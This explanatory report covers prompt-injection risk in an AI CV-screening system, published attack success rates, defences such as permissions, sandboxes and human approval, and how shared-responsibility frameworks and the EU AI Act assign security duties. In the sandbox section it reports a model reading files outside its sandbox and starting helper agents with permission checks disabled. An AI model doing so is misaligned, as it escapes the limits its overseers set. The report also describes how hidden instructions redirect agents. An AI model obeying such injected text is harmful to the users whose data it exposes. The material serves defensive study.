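To counter hidden text, the firm's application could turn each page into an image and read the words from that, so the model would receive only what a person could see. But the candidate could also write the instruction in plain view and hope that nobody reads the CV. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either. David C points out that there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. It is also hard to tell an instruction from ordinary persuasion, because every CV is supposed to influence the ranking and plenty of honest applicants describe themselves as the ideal candidate.

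### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. A poorly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there.

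Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries. The program sends the command and the name separately, and the database treats the name as data no matter what it contains.

In the NCSC's December 2025 article, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect an equally complete fix. A database keeps instructions and data apart, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to prioritize certain instructions, mark outside text as data or run a program that looks for injections. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one, and thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

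He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

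This is a strong argument that no guarantee exists, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data could still learn to respect one almost every time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's tests no attack on its Opus 5 model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because a perfect score in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, whereas a parameterised query holds however many times an attacker tries.

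### Attack rates in 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, their reports on how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 indirect injections from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

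OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, reports that the model repels 99.99% of direct injections but fails against 8.5% of indirect ones, the kind the CV firm's applicants would be using. The article compares this with 4.8% for Opus 5, Anthropic's figure for 15 attempts, so the 8.5% probably also refers to 15 attempts. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern, with failure rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

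All these figures depend on how good the attacker is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that published defences that do well against a fixed set of known attacks mostly fail against attackers who adapt to them. Automated attackers are also improving. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a model trained to attack other models succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The Gray Swan benchmark has also become harder. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. After Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks, the September system card gave 4.8% for the same model.

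Anthropic therefore ran further tests with more determined attackers. The added safeguards in the table are programs that check incoming text for injections. For browsing only, they also include a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with added safeguards | Scenarios with a success with added safeguards |
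|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The high coding figures are largely due to another safeguard. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This may make Fable 5.1 look slightly more secure than it is, because the filter probably diverted the most aggressive attacks. But it shows that a protection against one kind of abuse can weaken the defence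 against another. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

Defenses have improved quickly in some settings. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers working through a computer's screen had a 78.6% chance of beating Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards within 200 attempts. By September, the same number of attempts beat Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios. The two tests may not have been equally hard, but the difference is large. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

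Anthropic considers its test attackers unrealistically strong, because they train on the test scenarios and can try hundreds of times. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The CV firm's applicants are in an even weaker position, because they can submit perhaps one CV per vacancy and can't see the score. But an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker can expect to succeed about once.

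The firm can't assume that any of these rates apply to its own system. It runs an open-weight model without Anthropic's safeguards, and the tests count drastic events such as leaked or deleted data, whereas an injection in a CV might only move a candidate up a few places. The firm would have to measure that effect itself by ranking the same CVs with and without planted instructions.

### When the model's output becomes a command

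Prompt injection is more dangerous in an agent, a system in which the model can take actions such as sending emails or running commands. The model writes a request for an action, the software around it carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent only to summarize an inbox, but one email contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outsider. If the attack works, the mail server receives a normal request from the user's account, with valid credentials, and has no reason to refuse it.

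When an agent can use tools, a weakness in the model layer becomes a problem for the infrastructure. David C advises developers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, and to work out the worst that could happen. Developers should then limit the agent's actions with ordinary code, which the attacker can't override with a prompt.

**Permissions** determine which actions a model can take. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Suppose the CV firm wants its model to search old applications and email candidates. An applicant isn't allowed to read other people's CVs or write in the employer's name, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while it is reading an applicant's CV.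 The firm could have the CV read by a copy of the model that has no tools and returns only a score. Ordinary code could then send one of two standard emails based on that score. Hidden instructions in the CV might still raise the score, but they couldn't expose anyone else's data.

**Sandboxes** limit what an action can reach. If a coding agent can access only one project's files and has no internet connection, a successful injection can ruin the project but can't send the company's passwords anywhere. Sandboxes are conventional software, though, and can have flaws. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, exploit such a flaw to read files outside its sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In internal use, it also found very rare cases in which the model started helper agents with their permission checks disabled.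 Anthropic doesn't attribute these cases to prompt injection, but they suggest that an agent's permissions should be kept where the agent can't change them.

**Human approval** is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments. It works only if the approver can see what the agent is about to do. Edelman, Rando and colleagues (2026) studied injections that conceal themselves, in which the agent carries out a harmful action but gives no hint of it in its final reply. A request to approve an email should therefore show its actual recipient and text, taken directly from the pending command, rather than the agent's description. People also stop reading requests if they receive dozens of harmless ones a day.

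By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now uses one program to inspect incoming text and another to block actions that look dangerous. An attack has to get past both, and none did in the browser tests against Fable 5.1. But these programs can misclassify text or actions, whereas no injection can make an agent send email if it lacks permission to do so.

David C also recommends recording the agent's inputs, outputs and actions. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed commands may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

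### Two disputes over Cursor

The maker of an agent tool decides which of these limits apply by default. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, has been the subject of two disputes about its defaults. It is based on Microsoft's VS Code, whose Workspace Trust feature restricts what an unfamiliar project can do until the user approves it. In September 2025, Oasis Security reported that Cursor came with this feature turned off, so a malicious project could run code as soon as a developer opened it. Cursor replied that Workspace Trust disables AI features its users want. It advised developers to turn Workspace Trust on, or use a basic text editor, when they suspected a project was malicious.

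Cursor's reply has some merit, because few people would buy an AI editor whose AI is off whenever they open a new project. But the advice only helps developers who already suspect a project, and an attacker will try to make it look ordinary.

The second dispute concerns a similar flaw on Windows. *Cursor 0day*, published in July 2026 by the AI security company Mindgard, describes how Cursor could run a malicious program from a project folder without asking the user. Mindgard had reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. Cursor's head of security blamed an automation failure for the lack of a response and invited Mindgard to report the flaw again through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. The new report was closed as "Informative and out of scope". After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. According to Mindgard, Cursor then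 stopped answering but released dozens of new versions, and every version tested was still vulnerable. Mindgard published the flaw so that users could protect themselves, for example by opening untrusted projects only on an isolated machine.

Mindgard sells security testing and is the only source for this account of Cursor's conduct, but its technical case is strong. The user sees no warning and makes no choice, so it is hard to call the result a user's mistake. The flaw is a conventional bug in how the editor looks for a program, and it doesn't involve prompt injection or the model. Cursor could fix it in its own code, so it has a much weaker excuse than a maker that declines to promise a cure for prompt injection.

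Some makers apply the same label to prompt injection itself. The Security Boulevard article on shared responsibility comes from a company whose researchers had reported ways to steal data from AI tools, exploit AI browsers and corrupt the stored memories of AI systems. Vendors "almost universally" replied that it wasn't their problem. They accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection and user error as out of scope, and often described attacks as social engineering, meaning that someone had tricked the user. The article doesn't name the vendors, so their side is hard to judge, and it says their position may be technically defensible. But in indirect prompt injection, the attacker tricks the model, often without the user ever seeing the injected text. A vendor that accepts responsibility for the model can't easily exclude an attack that works because the model confuses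 data with instructions.

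## How shared-responsibility frameworks divide the work

When a vendor rules prompt injection out of scope, someone else has to deal with it and may not know that. Shared-responsibility frameworks try to prevent this by specifying in advance who secures each part of a system. The AI versions adapt an approach that cloud companies have long used with their customers.

### The cloud model

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon's cloud company handles security "of" the cloud, from the buildings up to the virtualisation layer, and customers handle security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever they put there.

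The division of responsibility depends on what the customer rents from AWS. Customers that rent bare machines, like the CV firm, patch the operating system themselves. Customers that rent only storage leave that patching to AWS and manage their data, encryption settings and access permissions.

NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) uses the industry's names for three ways of dividing the work. With infrastructure as a service, the cloud company provides only the bare machine. With platform as a service, it also runs the operating system and the software on which customers build. With software as a service, it runs the finished application too. Customers are always responsible for their data and accounts. The CV firm rents infrastructure and sells software as a service, so it has the larger share of the work both as a customer and as a provider.

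According to the NSA, customers often assume that the cloud company protects more than it does. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions without anyone at the cloud company checking them, and the company isn't responsible for detecting a break-in that a customer's mistake made possible. If the CV firm opens the wrong port, for example, it may have to detect any resulting break-in itself.

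### Why AI strains the model

Shared responsibility works in cloud computing because each component usually has one obvious owner. For example, whoever runs an operating system can patch it. But an AI model's response to a CV depends on the developer's training, the firm's fine-tuning and prompt, the employer's job description and the applicant's text.

CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' processes apart. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and limiting the chatbot's access to data. The company that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data and planned for incidents. Better work by any of the four might have prevented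 the leak or limited it.

Customers also can't inspect the models they rely on. The buyer of a commercial model never sees the weights, and the CV firm has the file but can't find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers. Ordinary cloud customers usually can't test the underlying infrastructure either and have to rely on independent auditors, but those auditors can check whether the cloud company patches its servers.

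Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) proposes extending the audit system to AI, with evidence at each handoff between suppliers. Model companies would have to produce something like a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses how well a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such a report could show that a developer restricts access to its training data, but not that the finished model has no backdoor.

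### Three ways to divide the work

CoSAI's framework assigns responsibility for five layers to eight roles. The layers are business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. For agents, accountability also depends on how independently the agent acts. The organisation using the agent is accountable if a person starts each action. The application developer is accountable if the agent carries out plans under approval or supervision. If the agent works largely alone, the developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform.

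Microsoft divides responsibility into three layers: the AI platform, the application and its usage. According to a Microsoft e-book, customers who bring their own model to its cloud secure the model, the data and the application. Those who build on its hosted models secure their application and its usage, and those who buy a finished Copilot assistant manage its usage and protect their own data. Microsoft recommends starting with the finished assistant and leaving custom models to organisations with deep expertise. This is sensible security advice for a small firm, though following it also means buying more from Microsoft.

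The third scheme began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with 13 principles. ETSI turned it into a European standard that December with few changes. Both documents assign most of the work to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy it. Data custodians control data access and integrity.

| Threat | CoSAI | Microsoft | UK code and ETSI standard |
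|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Model providers check training data and document its history; data suppliers track where it came from | Not named, but whoever runs the platform safeguards the training data | Everyone with access to the data checks it; developers record where public data came from |
| Theft | No owner named; platform providers secure the infrastructure, and whoever serves the model secures the interface | Not named, but whoever runs the platform safeguards the weights | Developers protect confidential weights and limit queries |
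| Prompt injection | Split between model provider, platform provider, application developer and deploying organisation | Microsoft filters inputs on its hosted services; customers are accountable for mitigating the risk | Developers and operators design the system to withstand attacks |
| Patching | Model providers disclose flaws; on rented machines, the customer runs the operating system and serving software | Not named, but whoever runs a component generally secures it | Developers issue updates "where possible"; operators pass them on |

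The frameworks differ most on prompt injection. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for a weak model, whereas Microsoft tells customers that they "remain accountable" for mitigating the risk. But customers can't retrain Microsoft's model to resist injection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that developers have ongoing work to do on injection.

Who CoSAI holds accountable can depend on how an input is classified. In finished applications, it makes the customer accountable for "user input" and the application developer accountable for "retrieved documents". A CV that the employer uploads by hand is arguably user input. If the firm's software fetches the same CV from the employer's recruitment database, it becomes a retrieved document, and accountability for the instruction hidden in it moves from the employer to the firm.

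CoSAI mentions data poisoning and model theft by name only in a sample prompt for having a language model work out who owns each risk. It also breaks its rule of one accountable party per component, most obviously for agents that work largely alone. Its table for rented infrastructure contradicts itself by labelling every layer both "customer-owned", meaning the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed", meaning the provider owns and operates it.

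ETSI is more specific about poisoning. Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so ETSI requires them to document where their public data came from. It recommends recording the address and date of each web page so that developers can check whether a page later reported as poisoned was in their data. To prevent cloning through queries, ETSI requires developers to limit access to any interface they offer to customers, while Google assigns this defence to whoever builds the application. The CV firm both develops the model and builds the application, so this difference doesn't affect it.

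ETSI's phrase "where possible" is realistic, because many weaknesses in models have no known fix. Developers have to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators have to tell the people who use the system.

None of the three frameworks clearly assigns a role to the maintainers of free model-serving software. CoSAI has one role for suppliers of agent frameworks and another for whoever runs a model server, but a volunteer who writes ordinary serving software doesn't fit either role well. ETSI's developer role covers those who create or adapt models or systems, and serving software is arguably neither. ETSI requires a company that uses an outside component to assess the component's risks. The UK government adds that companies that sell models or components without developing or deploying them are probably outside its code.

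### Cost, control and profit

These disagreements reflect three different reasons for giving somebody a duty. One is that the party can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Economists who study law call this party the "cheapest cost avoider". It is often a supplier, since a single change to a product can protect thousands of customers.

Responsibility can also fall to whoever has control. Microsoft adopts this principle almost outright, stating that security responsibilities "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". The advantage is that the responsible party can always act, though it may not know that it needs to.

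The profit principle assigns the duty to secure a system to whoever makes money from it. Otherwise a company could profit from an insecure product while others bear the losses.

All three principles make the cloud company responsible for securing a data centre, because it controls the building, can guard it more cheaply than its customers could and charges them for the service. The principles conflicted in the 2019 breach of Capital One, a US bank that kept data on AWS. An intruder got past a badly configured firewall, obtained login credentials from an internal AWS service and stole data on about 100 million people.

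Capital One controlled the firewall, so the control principle puts the duty on the bank. *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, an article from the security research firm Securosis, still holds AWS partly responsible, because AWS could have made such mistakes much less likely or impossible. AWS has since introduced a safer version of the internal service, which customers can enforce as a default. That change costs far less overall than having every customer configure every firewall perfectly, so the cost principle favours giving the duty to AWS. The profit principle doesn't single out either company, because both were making money from the arrangement.

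The principles conflict more when the AI tool is free. The maintainers of the CV firm's serving framework could protect many users by requiring a password by default, but the firm controls the running copy, and the firm and the cloud company make the money. If volunteers had to secure every company that downloaded their code, many would stop publishing it. It seems fair to expect maintainers to provide safe defaults and prompt warnings, which take relatively little effort, and to leave the daily security work to the firm that sells the product.

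### The CV firm's share

CoSAI would count the CV firm as an application developer and a model server, and probably also as a model provider because it fine-tunes a model. Under the ETSI standard, the firm is a developer, system operator and data custodian.

The table applies these roles to the main threats. "Prevent" means a party can stop at least some attempts. "Limit" means the party can only reduce the damage.

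| Threat | Cloud company | Tool maintainers | Model developer | CV firm | Employer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through the cloud company's own systems | Prevent, detect | – | – | Limit | – | – |
| Attack on a flaw in the serving framework | Limit | Prevent | – | Prevent, detect | – | – |
| Theft of the fine-tuned weights file | Prevent | Prevent | – | Prevent, detect | – | – |
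| Cloning through queries | – | Limit | – | Prevent, detect | Prevent | – |
| Poisoned web text in the original training data | – | – | Prevent, detect | Detect | Limit | – |
| Dishonest grades in the fine-tuning data | – | – | – | Prevent, detect | Limit | – |
| Instructions hidden in a CV | – | – | Prevent | Prevent, detect | Detect | The attacker |

Some of these entries are weak. For example, the firm has little chance of detecting a backdoor in the downloaded model. The employer can help prevent cloning only by protecting its own login from theft.

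The firm has work to do in every row, including the last four, where the cloud company has none because they are all attacks on the model or its data. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* likewise states that a cloud provider is generally not responsible for security flaws in a model that a customer chooses to run. If the firm moved to a hosted model with a built-in input filter, the cloud company could also block some of the hidden instructions.

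An honest applicant can't do anything about any of these threats, even though a poisoned model could keep them from getting a job. The UK code and the ETSI standard define "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this definition excludes a rejected applicant. The "not" is presumably a mistake, but ETSI kept it when it adopted the code.

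### Duties that depend on a contract

Unless a law adopts them, these frameworks bind only through contracts. The UK code is voluntary, and no one has to follow a European standard just because it has been published. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to law, contracts and company policy. ETSI sets no direct requirements for cloud companies, and only recommends that developers and operators sign cloud contracts that support compliance.

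CoSAI's timetable gives companies 30 days to plan and another month to add tables of responsibilities to their vendor contracts. A large bank might manage that, but a small firm usually has to accept a cloud company's standard terms. The CV firm's only agreement with the tool maintainers and the model developer is probably a licence, and such licences typically disclaim all warranties. CoSAI may hold the developer accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection, but the firm has no contract that entitles it to a better model.

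A contract between suppliers doesn't bind outsiders. In a post announcing its framework, CoSAI (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The passenger's claim was against the airline, regardless of how the airline and its suppliers had divided the work.

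### Do the frameworks favour suppliers?

Critics argue that suppliers use shared responsibility to pass their duties to customers. Securosis says the cloud model forced providers to build secure basic services, but also "pushed blame for misconfigurations onto customers". It adds that a US government review criticised Microsoft for charging extra for security tools that customers needed to reduce their risk. The vendors who told Security Boulevard's researchers that prompt injection wasn't their problem were similarly shifting responsibility.

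Suppliers also write many of these frameworks. The contributors to CoSAI's framework include Cisco, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. But it gives model companies more responsibility than Microsoft's does, so suppliers' interests don't fully explain how the frameworks divide the work.

Cloud companies can reply that they don't choose their customers' settings and often can't tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, since some services are meant to be public. They have also partly accepted the criticism. Google Cloud admits that shared responsibility can be hard to understand because it requires detailed knowledge of every service a customer uses. It now promotes "shared fate", in which the provider helps customers with their share of the security work. Dark Reading's *What Is the Shared Fate Model* says that providers should ship services with secure defaults, although customers will always keep some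 responsibility.

Safe defaults work well against open ports and missing passwords, but no default setting reliably stops prompt injection or removes an unknown backdoor. Against these threats, a supplier can offer better training, test results and an honest list of the model's weaknesses. The list costs by far the least, so a framework that lets suppliers warn about a weakness instead of fixing it gives them less reason to keep working on a fix. The warning still helps the CV firm decide what to let its model do, and helps employers decide how far to rely on the rankings.

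## Whom the EU AI Act holds responsible

CoSAI's framework and the UK code are voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding. It makes one party, the provider, responsible for the security of a complete high-risk AI system. Here the provider is the CV firm. The employer has narrower duties, paid suppliers mostly have to give the firm information, and the maintainers of free tools have almost no duties to it.

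### Article 15(5), sentence by sentence

The first sentence of Article 15(5), the Act's main security rule for high-risk systems, requires these systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities "to alter their use, outputs or performance", as published by the European Commission. This covers any kind of vulnerability, so the CV firm's system must withstand both a stranger who gets in through an unprotected Ray port and swaps the model for another, and an applicant who uses a hidden instruction to change the ranking.

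The sentence is about altering a system, so it doesn't clearly cover someone who only copies CVs or weights. It also applies only to unauthorised third parties. An applicant probably is one, because permission to submit a CV doesn't include permission to change the ranking. A recruiter who dishonestly grades the training CVs is harder to classify, because the firm authorised the recruiter to grade them.

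Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but the first sentence of Article 15(5) requires them to be resilient against attacks, without that qualifier. Read alone, it could require immunity, which no language model has against prompt injection. The second sentence limits the requirement by saying that technical solutions must be appropriate "to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Article 15(1) likewise requires only an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity.

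The second sentence doesn't mention the provider's size. Article 17, on quality management, does, and lets a small company run a simpler system than a large one. The CV firm can therefore keep simpler procedures than a multinational, but having only ten employees doesn't excuse a poorly protected ranking. An applicant who loses an interview to a cheat is equally badly off whatever the firm's size. The firm doesn't need the defences of a frontier AI company, though, because few state hackers would want to manipulate interviews for warehouse jobs.

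The third sentence requires measures against AI-specific vulnerabilities, "where appropriate", including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The measures have to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these, so a provider that relies on a filter also needs a plan for when it fails. The sentence doesn't specify who the attacker is, so it can cover the dishonest recruiter, and the inclusion of confidentiality attacks covers the thief who only copies. Prompt injection isn't named, but the list describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, and a hidden instruction in a CV fits that description.

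It is natural to read "where appropriate" together with the second sentence, so that a measure is appropriate if the system faces the attack and the measure would help. A factory that trains a small model only on readings from its own machines has little reason to guard against poisoned web pages. The CV firm has more reason to guard against hidden instructions, because strangers write the CVs it processes. Even if a provider read the phrase as permission to leave AI-specific attacks alone, it appears only in the third sentence, so the general duty in the first would still apply.

 

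*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) divides the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements and counts Article 15(5) as three blocks of obligation. It splits the text mechanically, at blank lines and words such as "shall", so the count reflects how the text is arranged and doesn't settle what it means. Four raters classified the requirements and found that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Most oblige companies to set up processes or produce documents.

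Lawyers have written little about these provisions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security rules for both high-risk systems and the most powerful models. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 15, and courts have had little chance to interpret it because it doesn't apply yet.

### When the rules apply

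*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems in the uses that the Act lists, including CV screening. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers moved the first date because the technical standards were late and some countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

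Systems already on sale have more time to comply. If the CV firm lawfully sells its first copy before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

This could discourage security improvements, because a firm keeps its exemption if it leaves an old model in place but might lose it by switching to a model that better resists prompt injection. The regulation doesn't define how large a design change has to be to end the exemption. An ordinary security patch is probably small enough to keep it, but a new underlying model may not be.

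The Commission can also relax some requirements, including Article 15, for AI in regulated products where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### The whole system and its parts

The provider answers for the system, but the system's weakest part may be a model that the provider didn't train and can't repair. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023), in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, offered four principles for such cases. The centre, which is the Commission's scientific service, was analysing the proposed Act nine months before lawmakers adopted the final one. Its principles mostly survive a comparison with the final text:

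| Principle (2023) | Final Act |
|---|---|
| The cybersecurity requirement covers the complete AI system, and its components only indirectly | Still true of Article 15, but Article 55 now regulates some models directly |
| The provider needs a security risk assessment based on the system's design | Article 9 requires continuous risk management, and Article 15(5) ties security measures to the risks |
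| Security takes a continuous approach that combines proven practices with AI-specific controls | Article 15(1) covers the system's whole lifecycle, and Article 15(5) covers both kinds of vulnerability |
| Known methods of securing models have limits, which other measures in the system can sometimes offset | No article states this, but Article 15(5) doesn't require the measures to be in the model |

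Under the first principle, the CV firm could comply while using a model that fails many injection tests, provided the rest of the system kept those failures from affecting anyone. If strangers can reach the server, the firm could fail to comply even with a very resistant model.

Some weaknesses are easy to offset. For example, denying the CV-reading model any tools protects other applicants' data. The ranking is harder to protect, because removing invisible text and having a person read the top-ranked CVs will catch only the cruder attempts to manipulate it.

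The Joint Research Centre accepts that offsetting won't always work, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging technologies may be unable to comply. Their providers would have to change the design or avoid the high-risk use. The NCSC's David C reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection on purely technical grounds.

Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports the system-wide reading. The recital, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 76*, covers attacks on training data, models and the underlying infrastructure. Under it, providers should take suitable measures, considering that infrastructure "as appropriate". But recitals guide interpretation without creating duties, and Article 15(5) doesn't mention infrastructure.

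The recital leaves some room for the tool makers' argument. The CV firm can rely on its cloud company to guard the building and keep customers' machines apart, without duplicating that work. But it has to know which protections it is relying on. If its own settings leave a port open, the firm can't argue that network security is someone else's responsibility.

### What the provider and the deployer owe

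Article 16 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to ensure that its system meets Article 15 and the other requirements for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Article 16*). The provider must also run a quality management system, keep documentation and retain any logs under its control (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 16*). It must put its name and contact address on the product or in its documents, so an employer who discovers an attack can contact it.

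The provider must also supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that buyers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover maintenance, including software updates. The CV firm, for example, might report how many CVs it tested and how often planted instructions moved a test CV up the ranking.

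Employers would struggle to compare such entries between products because cybersecurity has no standard unit. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but it doesn't name cybersecurity.

The employer, as deployer, has no general duty under the Act to secure the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system works, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under the employer's control for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Data protection law and other rules may add security duties.

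Employers' duty to follow instructions lets the CV firm pass some of the security work on to them. If the instructions tell employers to give each recruiter a separate login and to close the accounts of people who leave, an employer who ignores this breaches the Act. But it would be useless for the firm to tell employers to make the model resist hidden instructions, because they have no way to do it.

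Article 26 also requires the employer to ensure that the input data is relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls the data. This probably doesn't oblige the employer to search CVs for hidden instructions, because the rule is about data quality and applicants decide what their CVs contain.

Article 26 also requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to make or assist decisions about them. Honest applicants deserve to know this, but the disclosure slightly helps attackers, who learn that a hidden instruction might be worth trying. The employer can't protect its ranking by keeping the use of AI secret.

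### How another company becomes the provider

Responsibility can move to another company after the firm has sold its system. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A payroll company resells the CV system under its own brand |
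| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An employer retrains the ranking model on its own hiring records |
| Changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants |

An employer that buys the firm's CV system has only a deployer's duties, but one that builds a substitute out of a chatbot takes on all the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. Article 25's only mention of contracts that allocate the duties differently concerns rebranding, so an employer that retrains a model can't count on a contract to keep the original seller responsible.

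The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help has specifically included technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The chatbot company could avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, because the Act gives legal effect to a disclaimer in this case.

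A company can't easily use a disclaimer to keep its own product out of the high-risk category. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 on general-purpose systems, under which a provider has to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a chatbot company whose instructions explained how to compare job candidates probably couldn't avoid the high-risk category by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service.

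### What suppliers owe

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company whose products go into it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that this requirement extends beyond the operators of high-risk systems to the suppliers of their inputs. It adds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

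The article covers AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. The 2026 amendments added models to the list by name. "Services" seems broad enough to include the cloud company that rents machines to the CV firm. The cloud company might then have to provide audit reports or explain how it separates customers.

The firm may have little say in what these agreements contain, because a supplier with thousands of customers will probably offer every customer the same document. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, can recommend model contract terms, but they are voluntary.

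Fines may not help much either. The 2026 amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable, but the new provision refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". CERRE distinguishes operators from suppliers of inputs. If the authorities do the same, they could fine the CV firm for lacking an agreement but not necessarily the component supplier that refused to sign one.

Article 25(4) exempts anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. Recital 89 only encourages the exempt developers to publish documentation, such as model cards, which describe a model and its limits.

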